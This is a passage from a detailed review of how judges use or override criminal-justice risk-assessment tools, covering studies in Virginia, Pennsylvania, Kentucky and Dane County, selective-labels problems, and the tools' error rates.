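Judges can use a recommendation to deflect blame for a decision only if they know the recommendation exists. Pennsylvania's courts began using a sentencing tool in July 2020, and Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties about it. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

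The tool scored defendants from 0 to 18, but judges did not see the score. If it was low or high, the sentencing form showed the words "Additional Information", which advised the judge to order a background report on the defendant. If it was in the middle, the form showed "NA". An earlier design would have shown judges the score and how it compared with other people's, but the state's sentencing commission removed both after years of public opposition.

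Judges most often ignored the tool because they had no use for it. They had already settled on when to order background reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half thought the reports were unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail.

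Many judges also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form. One couldn't believe that the county was using such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Distrust of algorithms was a less important reason. About half the judges worried that the tool ignored defendants' humanity, and some worried about racial bias. But these objections usually came up later in the interviews, and most judges wanted more data at sentencing, such as evidence on which sentences reduce reoffending. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred a more detailed tool that the county already had. Pruss calls the judges' behaviour algorithm aversion, but the tool gave the safest and the riskiest defendants the same label, and such a label doesn't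 warrant much weight.

Pruss approached 86 judges, and only 17% took part. Some of the others declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so unfamiliarity with it was probably more common than the interviews suggest. Pruss had also campaigned against such technology and planned the questions with two consultants from a group that opposes life sentences without parole. But the commission's analysis supports the main result, since the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool was introduced. A more serious limit is that the tool never recommended a sentence. Judges who ignore advice to order a report might respond differently to a recommendation to keep someone out of prison.

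Indifference only partly explains why Virginia judges set risk scores aside, and ignorance of the state's sentencing tool can't account for most of the refusals. *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) found that some judges embraced the tool while others did not know what it did. But in the statewide survey that Garrett and Monahan ran in 2017–18, eight in ten of the 85 judges who replied said they were familiar with it.

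Some judges may have misunderstood the rules. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*, the state's commission responded to the survey by proposing a new line on the cover sheet. The line would tell judges that following the tool's recommendation of an alternative sentence is not a departure from the guidelines. A judge who didn't know this would have expected to have to explain in writing why they followed the tool.

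### Elections and careers

Judges have more reason to avoid blame when they could lose their jobs over it. *Roadblock to Reform* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018) compares Kentucky, where voters elect judges, with Virginia, where the legislature appoints them for eight years and decides whether to reappoint them. The median judge in Kentucky released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The median judge in Virginia diverted about 40% of the people whom the sentencing tool recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges in both states have a strong incentive to avoid looking soft on crime.

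They contrast this with New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after the state adopted risk assessment as part of a broad bail reform. The governor appoints judges there, and both governors in that period supported reform, so judges who wanted to please the governor had a reason to release people.

Comparing two states can't prove much about how the selection of judges affects their decisions. Elected and appointed judges overrode recommendations at similar rates, which could just as easily mean that selection makes no difference. Stevenson and Doleac argue that both systems expose judges to politics, but testing that would require a state where judges face no such pressure. The states' figures also cover different decisions, bail in Kentucky and sentencing after a felony conviction in Virginia. New Jersey is a third case, but it changed its bail law at the same time, so the comparison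 isn't clean.

The differences within each state are also hard to explain this way. Some judges in Kentucky released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. In Virginia, diversion rates for recommended defendants ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. Local politics might explain some of the spread in Kentucky, where judges have different voters, but it is less likely to in Virginia, where all the judges in the comparison answer to the same legislature.

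Better evidence comes from following the same judges over time. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges give harsher sentences as their re-election approaches. The judge and the method of selection stay the same, so the approaching vote is a likely cause. But that research is about how severe sentences are, and a judge can become harsher without giving any more or less weight to a risk score.

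Besides the threat of losing office, a judge's independence may affect whether they follow a score. In *Risk Assessment as Policy*, Hausman (2024) found that US immigration officers almost never overrode a risk tool's recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that they may lack the independence to do so. This is plausible, but independent officials can behave in much the same way. In Virginia's pretrial study, judges were free to disagree with officers, yet they released only 3.7% of the people officers had not recommended for release.

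### Missing alternatives

Some Virginia judges said they had no diversion programmes to use, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group. In Garrett and Monahan's survey, seven in ten judges rated the alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and another 5% called them virtually non-existent. Three-quarters said more alternatives would change their sentencing. One judge described a thirteen-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service.

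Judges may give these survey answers partly because a shortage of treatment is easier to admit than fear of bad press. But the answers fit the link that Garrett and Monahan found in sentencing records between the availability of local treatment and sentences without jail.

The differences between places are too large to be due to chance. Across Virginia's 31 judicial circuits, the share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative sentence in the 2016 fiscal year ranged from 22% to 67%, compared with a state average of 42%. A typical circuit had about 110 such defendants, so chance would rarely move its rate by more than about 10 points. Individual judges ranged from 7% to 85%, but each had only about 20 low-risk defendants, so chance could explain much more of that spread.

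Places that pay for drug treatment may also have more lenient judges and prosecutors to begin with, so better treatment may not cause the difference. Stevenson and Doleac point out that diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties, where a lack of programmes should be less of a problem. To settle the matter, researchers would need to see whether the same judges diverted more people after a new programme opened.

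The larger weakness of this explanation is that many alternatives need no programme. In 2016, the most common alternative sentence in Virginia was supervised probation, and almost half of the people who received an alternative got some time in jail, often in place of a longer prison term. A judge in a county with no drug clinic could still have chosen either. The explanation is even weaker for bail in Kentucky, where following the recommendation just meant not asking for money.

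### Where the explanations disagree

Each explanation implies something different about which recommendations judges will follow.

| Explanation | More likely to follow | More likely to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Harsh recommendations, and lenient ones that offer enough cover | Lenient ones when a mistake would cause an outcry |
| A reason to give in court | Any that match the judge's own view | Any that don't |
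| Indifference | None, except by coincidence | None on purpose |
| Elections and careers | Those that please whoever controls the judge's job | Lenient ones when voters or legislators want toughness |
| Missing alternatives | Lenient ones where services exist | Lenient ones where they don't |

In a court with severe judges, all five explanations could produce the pattern in Virginia and Utah, where judges accepted advice against release much more readily than advice in favour of it, so the pattern is little help in choosing between them. It was reversed in another criminal court setting, where, according to figures Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Fear of blame can't easily explain why judges would so often release people against advice, but their own lenient views could.

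Young defendants in Virginia are another problem for the blame explanation. Judges were lenient towards them even without a recommendation to protect the judges from blame, which is when blame should have worried them most. None of the five explanations accounts for this leniency very well.

The predictions also conflict after a highly publicised crime. If recommendations protect judges from blame, judges should follow them more often when the public is angry, even when the tool recommends release. If judges care mainly about looking tough, they should override more release recommendations. According to Esthappan's summary of the study by Angelova and colleagues, judges did become more likely to impose harsh conditions against the tool's advice. Any protection a release recommendation offers therefore seems to be weakest after such a crime, when judges most need it.

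Opening new services would be another way to test these explanations. If a lack of alternatives is the main obstacle, judges in a county that opens a treatment centre should follow lenient recommendations more often, even if the form and training stay the same. If judges don't read the recommendations, they may still send more people to treatment, but the increase should be about the same for people with and without a recommendation.

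Virginia's switch to the PSA will provide another test, because judges will still get scores but will lose the old grid's recommendations to release people. The blame explanation predicts that they will release fewer low-scoring defendants, since a score alone protects a judge less from blame, whereas removing the grid should make no difference if judges were ignoring it. Albright reports that releases by US immigration officers fell by half after their agency removed release recommendations from its tool, although the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time. Any fall in Virginia would probably be smaller, because judges there refused most release recommendations when they had them.

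## Whether overriding the tool improves decisions

A judge who overrides a tool may be using information it lacks or making a mistake. One judge might detain a low-scoring man because the police report describes him threatening a witness, which the checklist doesn't count. Another might detain a low-scoring woman because she lives in the next state, although that is a weak predictor of whether she will come to court. Both decisions would appear in the records as harsh overrides. Because both defendants stayed in jail, the records can't show how either would have behaved if released.

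### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80 of them. A tool would also have released 80, but not quite the same 80.

| | Defendants | Failed before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool would both release | 70 | 7 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 3 |
| Only the tool would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither would release | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's failure rate is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. The tool's failure rate depends on the ten people whom only the tool would have released. It is 7 in 80, or about 9%, if none of them would have failed, and 17 in 80, or about 21%, if all of them would have. The judge's overrides reduced failures if more than three of the ten would have failed, but the court never learns how many would have because the judge did not release them.

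A common shortcut, which can make good overrides look like mistakes, is to assume that the ten people the judge jailed would have behaved like released people with the same score. If one in ten of those released people failed, the tool's rate would be 8 in 80, or 10%, and the judge would look worse than the tool. But if the judge jailed the ten because their files described threats or plans to flee, and five of them would have failed, the tool's rate would be 15% and the overrides would have been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac used this shortcut for Virginia's sentencing tool. Stevenson and Doleac's estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised reoffending slightly is therefore tentative.

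Lenient overrides are easier to check than harsh ones. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same imbalance at a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record if the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, because the loan was never made.

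### Lenient and strict judges

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem in 2018 by using differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the ten that an algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80, without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

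According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations for the remaining people, whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, under a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen. These simulations produced the predicted cuts of up to a quarter in crime or up to two-fifths in jailing.

The judges did worse than the algorithm partly because they were inconsistent about the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and jailing low-risk people who faced serious ones. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did,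 presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

The main objection is that judges may care about more than risk. A judge might release a mother with a high score because nobody else can look after her children, and the simulation would count that as a mistake. Researchers call this the *omitted payoff* problem. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced it by studying bail, where the law told judges to consider only flight and rearrest. The simulated gains remained when they accounted for defendants' jobs and marriages. But judges may still consider other factors despite the law.

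Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide only where judges made such mistakes improved on the judges' own decisions, but the results of letting it make every decision were ambiguous and depended on how a policymaker weighted each kind of error. Both studies compared judges with a model that would replace them, so neither tested whether judges override a tool well.

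### Overrides at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges improve decisions by overriding a risk tool, using 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants. The 62 judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, and were much more likely to reject advice to detain than advice to release. They released 83% of defendants before trial, some of whom had to pay bail first.

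The analysis first separates a judge's severity from her skill. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking of defendants but wants to release fewer of them will stop earlier in that ranking. Her failure rate will match the tool's at that release rate, however many recommendations she overrides. It will differ only if she ranks defendants differently. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with the tool's safest 80%, rather than with its actual recommendations.

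Angelova and colleagues next needed the failure rate for the 80% of defendants the tool rated safest, some of whom the judges had jailed. Judges in this city work in shifts, and which judge hears a case in a given shift and period is close to random, so all 62 judges see a similar mix of low-scoring defendants. Some judges release nearly all of these defendants, and the more a judge releases, the closer that judge's failure rate comes to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to where a judge would release everyone. This gave an estimated failure rate of 13.8% for defendants the tool recommended for release and 14.7% for all defendants.

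They repeated this for a series of cutoffs, from about the safest 70% up to everyone, to get the tool's failure rate at every release rate the judges used. Then they compared each judge with the tool. A judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck, so they adjusted for chance before estimating the share of judges who did worse than the tool.

That share was 90%. On average, judges' discretion raised the failure rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the tool to choose whom to release, while releasing the same number of defendants, would prevent about 300 failures a year. The 90% figure is unchanged in their final article, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

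Random assignment of judges makes this answer possible. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could only have assumed the best or the worst about how everyone in jail would have behaved if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The 90% figure is the share of judges who do worse than the tool overall, not the share of overrides that were bad. A judge in that group may still make many good overrides, such as keeping a man in jail after he has threatened his wife.

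Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This finding is less certain, because its standard error of 14 points implies a plausible range of about 41% to 97%. It relies on comparing the 15.9% of released defendants who failed with the estimated 14.7% who would have failed if judges had released everyone. Taken literally, these figures mean that the people judges jailed were safer on average than the people they released. But the 14.7% estimate could easily be off by 2 points, so the judges may have done slightly better than a lottery.

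The finding that favors the tool is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and then made the assumptions most favorable to the judges, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

One could object here too that judges have other aims, although bail law in this city also limits them to considering the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. A judge might, for example, accept more missed court dates to prevent violence. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each failure by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The figure was at least 74% in every group they checked, whether defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. None of these checks covers family circumstances,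 so a judge who often released parents for their children's sake could still look unskilled.

### The judges who did better than the tool

The remaining 10% would be about six judges, but Angelova and colleagues can't identify them because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy. They put every judge with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the tool into a weaker group and everyone else into a stronger group. The stronger group probably includes some judges who do worse than the tool, but its failure rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher. These differences weren't just luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

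The stronger judges overrode the tool no less often than the others, and they did not differ noticeably in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Police work was the only background that mattered, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

Both groups used the facts in the score in much the same way. They released similar shares of defendants at each score, and both were harsher than the score implied towards people on probation or parole. The differences were in how they used other information:

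- Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no phone number or lived out of state, which did little to predict failure. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or whom a pretrial officer had marked as a threat, which did predict it.
- Weaker judges set money bail about 10 points more often for people with the same score. To do this well, a judge has to know what the defendant can afford, and the tool's report doesn't say. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment.
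- Weaker judges accounted for the harsher decisions that followed an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime, releasing 5.6 points fewer people over the next four shifts. Stronger judges hardly changed, though the estimates are too imprecise for much confidence in the gap.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and money.

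These differences explain only a small part of the performance gap. Judges in this city usually decide from a written report, before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so Angelova and colleagues could code much of what the judges had seen. But the judges' predictable use of the coded facts accounts for about 1 point of the weaker group's 3.5-point deficit and 0.1 of the stronger group's 1.5-point advantage. The stronger judges may be picking up details that are hard to code, such as the wording of a charge, but the study doesn't identify them.

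Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on discretion is right, because the value of discretion depends on the judge. Most judges would make better decisions if they followed the tool strictly, but the best judges would make worse ones. The researchers leave open how courts should constrain the least skilled judges, and suggest training judges on which facts matter, telling them which released defendants later failed, and adding the information that good judges use to the tool.

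A court would find it hard to give discretion only to its best judges, because the researchers couldn't reliably identify them even with more than three years of cases. It would be easier to restrict a bad practice for all judges, for example by requiring them to check what a defendant can afford before setting money bail.

### The Dane County trial

An experiment avoids much of this statistical reconstruction. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk gave each new case the next number in order. Court staff printed the PSA's scores and recommendation, with the criminal history behind them, for the person who set bail only if the last digit was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group or the other.

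The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners, who act as judges at a first appearance, chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, the county's term for release on recognizance. They always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family. The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and was accused of throwing a woman to the floor and punching her. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA.

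The first analysis covered 1,891 people whose cases began in the first year. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA and 705 of the 948 in the group with it, so the PSA made the judge neither harsher nor more lenient overall. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports counts from the same data showing that the PSA did change some decisions.

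| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |

Seeing the PSA therefore raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% agreement for judges who had the PSA, but in this table 70% is the agreement rate when the judge did not see it. The PSA made the judge slightly more lenient with some people and slightly harsher with others, and the two changes cancelled out.

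As in the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected harsher recommendations far more often than lenient ones, the reverse of the pattern in Virginia and Utah.

Defendants behaved almost the same with and without the PSA. In both groups, about 29–30% missed a court date and 27–28% committed a new crime. New violent crimes were slightly more common with the PSA, at 6.3% against 5.2%, but the difference could be chance. Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for high-risk men, and found no substantial effect on racial differences. The share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, but the trial included only 400 women and this increase could also be chance.

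### Judge alone, judge with the PSA, PSA alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also counted errors, because two groups can have the same failure rate even if the decisions in one group are more accurate. The records show false negatives, people who failed after release on a signature bond, but not false positives, people who were given cash bail without needing it.

Random assignment lets researchers measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there are. Suppose 70 in every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Chance decides who gets the PSA, so this number is about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of the 70 without the PSA and to 55 with it, needless cash bail falls from 18 people to 15. If the true number is 75, the same bond decisions mean needless cash bail falls from 23 to 20, also by three.

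Applying this to the counts that Imai and colleagues published gives these changes when the judge had the PSA, as a share of all defendants:

| Type of failure | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 points | +0.6 points |
| New crime | −1.1 points | −0.7 points |
| New violent crime | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |

Chance alone could move most of these figures by about 4 points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and also found no significant change in either kind of error. A large improvement in the judge's accuracy is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

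The method assumes that the PSA can affect defendants only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that this assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about the recommendation and that changed the defendant's behavior. In the hearing the Associated Press described, the commissioner mentioned the PSA in front of the defendant. A defendant who hears that he was scored as low risk might take his promise to behave more seriously, though the effect is probably small.

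Estimating how the PSA would do alone is harder, because no group of defendants had bail set by the PSA alone. When the PSA and the judge both chose a signature bond, the outcome is on record. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, which happened in fewer than one in ten cases, no one knows how the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the results if all of these defendants would have failed and if none would have. They narrowed the range by combining the two groups, since each includes some outcomes that the other lacks.

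Even this range was narrow enough to show that following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's own decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. For violent crime, it would also have led to more errors in total. A large language model also did worse than the judge on the same test, but that was in 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

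### Why the studies disagree about the tool

The tool outperformed nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the judge outperformed the tool in Dane County. The two studies tested the tool on different tasks, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to.

Angelova and colleagues let the tool release as many people as the judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A tool can rank people well and still do badly on this second test if the policy that turns its scores into recommendations uses the wrong cutoffs.

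For violent crime, whichever side favored cash bail more often was almost bound to have the higher error rate, because only about 6% of defendants committed a violent crime. If a court sets cash bail for 36% of people, at least 30% of all defendants must be false positives, however well the tool ranks them. At the judge's 25%, the minimum is 19%. The headline comparison counts a false positive and a false negative equally, so a court that set no cash bail would have had an error rate of about 6%, lower than the judge's or the tool's. Someone who thinks preventing one assault is worth ten needless bail payments would score the decisions differently. Imai and colleagues similarly point out that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing new crimes.

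The tools and the information available to judges also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and updated it several times, and its scores predicted failure almost as well as a machine-learning model. Dane County used the PSA's standard weights, and the scores seem to have sorted its defendants poorly. Its commissioners also had more information, with a sworn police account and sometimes arguments from both lawyers. In the mid-Atlantic city, prosecutors almost never attended and public defenders said little. Judges with more information should have more to add to a score, though no trial has tested this by varying what they are given.

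### The full trial and later evidence

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the complete Dane County results in January 2024. It covered all 30 months of cases and found moderate changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58% when the commissioner didn't. Most of the others moved to cash bail of $500 or less. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. The rate of new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it.

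Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both as best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't distinguish risk well in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Selective labels may account for some of that small difference, because the comparison leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout. If commissioners kept the high scorers who worried them most in jail, the high scorers who got out would look less risky than high scorers as a whole.

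The other explanation is that bail itself has little effect on behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would fail under one bail decision but not under another. The PSA moved about 13 in every 100 people with a score of 5 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 responded, the change would prevent less than one failure per 100 people, which a trial of this size could hardly detect. But this can't explain why time in jail stayed the same, because better decisions should have spared some low-risk people a few nights there even if bail deterred nobody.

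The county decided to end the randomization before these results were available, when the researchers still had two years of follow-up to do. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a December 2019 memo by a county manager (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also describe more favourable results from a 2019 analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool and the odds of reoffending 15% lower, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The randomised Dane County trial found no such gains, and Virginia's sentencing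 tool didn't reduce reoffending either.

In the more recent Utah trial, seeing the PSA also changed judges' decisions only a little, although they had far more room to become lenient than Dane County's commissioners did.

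## Whether users can tell how often a tool is wrong

A judge who overrides a risk score thinks it is wrong about that defendant, so it helps to know how often it is wrong about similar defendants. Anyone can calculate this for Virginia's pretrial tool from counts that Danner and colleagues published in 2015.

### Three error rates from one table

The counts cover 14,382 defendants whom pretrial agencies supervised during the 2013–14 trial. Of these, 2,182 failed by missing court, getting arrested again or breaking a condition of release. The tool rated 3,338 defendants High, the top of its five levels. The levels are meant as likelihoods, but treating High as a prediction of failure and every other level as a prediction of success shows how often a judge who took the label at face value would be wrong.

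| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated High | 819 | 2,519 | 3,338 |
| Rated lower | 1,363 | 9,681 | 11,044 |
| Total | 2,182 | 12,200 | 14,382 |

Of the 3,338 people rated High, 819 (24.5%) later failed. They accounted for 37.5% of all 2,182 failures. Of the 12,200 people who did not fail, 2,519 were also rated High, a false positive rate of 20.6%.

The false positive rate, about one in five here, is the share of well-behaved defendants whom the tool flags. It is easily misread as the share of flagged defendants who behave well, which is much larger, at 75.5%. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a court that the tool clears about four in five of the defendants who would behave well, and the defence lawyer could truthfully reply that it is wrong about three in four of the people it flags.

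The High rating still carries information, since only 4.6% of the people rated Low failed. A court could catch more failures by also flagging the next level down, Above Average. It would then catch 64.0% of failures but flag 41.9% of the people who did not fail.

### When failure means something narrower

"Any failure" includes technical violations, such as missing an appointment with a pretrial officer. Virginia's bail statute concerns whether the defendant will appear and whether he is a danger to anyone, so a judge might reasonably want error rates that count only missed court dates and new arrests.

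| What counts as failure | Share of everyone who failed | Share of High defendants who failed | Failures caught | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 15.2% | 24.5% | 37.5% | 20.6% | 0.645 |
| Missed court date | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38.0% | 22.6% | 0.622 |
| New arrest | 5.5% | 8.6% | 36.5% | 22.4% | 0.621 |
| Technical violation | 8.8% | 15.2% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 0.655 |

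The share of failures caught and the false positive rate hardly change from row to row, but the chance that a defendant labeled High will fail drops sharply. A High defendant has roughly a one in four chance of failing in some way, but only a one in 15 chance of missing court, because missed court dates are rare. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the tool flags about 232, and only 15 of those miss a court date.

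Some people failed in more than one way, so adding the rows would count them more than once. But the counts still give a range for how many High defendants missed court, were arrested again, or both. The most it could be is 508, the sum of the two groups (220 and 288 people). The least it could be is 311, because 819 people failed and only 508 had a technical violation. (The two figures of 508 match by coincidence.) So between 9% and 15% of the people rated High did something that the bail statute is concerned with.

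The AUC column shows a similar pattern. Danner and colleagues grade AUC on a scale from earlier research, on which 0.64 to 0.70 is good and 0.55 to 0.63 is fair. Their tool barely rates as good at predicting failure of any kind, and rates as fair at predicting missed court dates and new arrests. It is best at predicting technical violations, which matter least to the release decision.

Even specialists sometimes misstate these measures. Danner and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.71 for a statistical model of judges' release decisions, and write that the model accurately predicts those decisions about 71% of the time. But AUC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. Judges released only 11.3% of these defendants, so someone who always predicted "not released" would have been right 88.7% of the time, with an AUC of 0.5.

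### Who is missing from the table

The error rates cover only defendants who were released under supervision. Officers assessed 10,547 people as High during the trial, about three times as many as appear in the table. The two samples don't match exactly, but the calculation clearly left out most people rated High, many of them because they stayed in jail. If 15% of the missing two-thirds would have failed, the true failure rate for everyone rated High would be about 18%. If 40% would have failed, it would be about 35%. The table doesn't show which estimate is closer.

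Supervision also changes the outcomes being measured. Nearly half of the defendants with a recorded supervision level were at the closest one, which under Praxis meant weekly meetings and a reminder before every court date. A defendant who would have missed his hearing without the reminder appears in the table as a false positive, even though the tool was right about him. Close supervision may also bias the results in the other direction by adding technical violations to the count, because an officer who sees a defendant every week will notice broken conditions that would otherwise be missed.

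The chance of failure also depends on how long a defendant is supervised. The median was 82 days, but the range was from one day to 560. A defendant whose case ends in two weeks has little opportunity to fail, so a judge deciding about a case that will take a year should expect a higher failure rate than average.

Error rates also go out of date. Virginia changed the weights and levels in 2016 and is now moving to a different tool, so a judge who had memorised the 2015 rates would need to learn new ones after each change.

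### What Virginia's sentencing judges were told

Virginia's judges got less information than this at sentencing, because the worksheet gave a rank but no probability. The state did have data on reoffending. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, gives the results of a 2012 check in which the sentencing commission counted new felony convictions within three years of release.

| | Share of offenders scored lower risk | Reconvicted, lower risk | Reconvicted, higher risk |
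|---|---|---|---|
| Drug offences | 63% | 12% | 44% |
| Larceny and fraud | 43% | 19% | 38% |

A recommendation for an alternative punishment therefore meant something different for a cocaine conviction than for a shoplifting one. The tool's error rates differed even more. Among offenders who were not reconvicted, it had scored about 27% of drug offenders as higher risk, compared with about half of larceny and fraud offenders. A judge who knew this might be more cautious about relying on the lack of a recommendation when sentencing someone for fraud.

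Training did little to help judges tell how often the tool was wrong. Garrett and Monahan asked the commission for everything it taught judges about the tool and received two slides from a 26-slide course for new judges. The slides, which were the only training judges received on the tool, briefly explained what it was and said that alternative punishments were possible and that following the recommendation was optional.

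Garrett and Monahan's 2017–18 survey gives some evidence of how well the judges knew the tool. It was anonymous and went to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges with a covering letter from the chief justice, and 85 replied. Sawyer (2018) gives a more detailed breakdown of the judges' familiarity with the tool in *Breaking open the "black box"*, an article for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration.

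| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with the tool | 29% very familiar, about half familiar, 22% slightly familiar or unfamiliar |
| How often they considered its results | About half always or almost always, about a third usually |
| Tool or experience | About half relied on both equally, about a third mainly on experience |
| Whether the risk of reoffending should affect sentences for drug and property crimes | Eight in ten said yes |
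| Whether having to give written reasons for refusing an alternative would increase its use | Six in ten said yes, but only a third wanted such a rule |

The 22% represents about 19 judges. It could be far from the statewide share, because 76 judges didn't answer and those who ignored the tool had less reason to. The share of all judges unfamiliar with the tool could be anywhere from 12%, if all 76 were familiar with it, to 59%, if none were.

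A judge can also be familiar with the tool, and know exactly where the box is on the form, without knowing how many people with a low score go on to reoffend. None of the questions covered this. Metz and colleagues interviewed 24 Virginia judges and found that some knew nothing of the tool's empirical basis.

Relying equally on the tool and on experience, as some judges said they did, makes sense if the two are about equally accurate. But the form gave judges no figure for the tool's accuracy, and nobody had given them one for their own. Many judges seem to assume that they are more accurate than a statistical assessment. Garrett and Monahan describe a survey by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt in which many of the 137 judges, from 37 states, held this view about sentencing, though the group was small and unrepresentative. Those judges may be right about themselves, but when Angelova and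 colleagues measured judges' accuracy in one large city, nine in ten ranked defendants less accurately than the tool did.

Judges may not know how much weight they give a score. Garrett and Monahan cite research on bail in which judges believed they drew on many kinds of information but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

### How people read "high risk"

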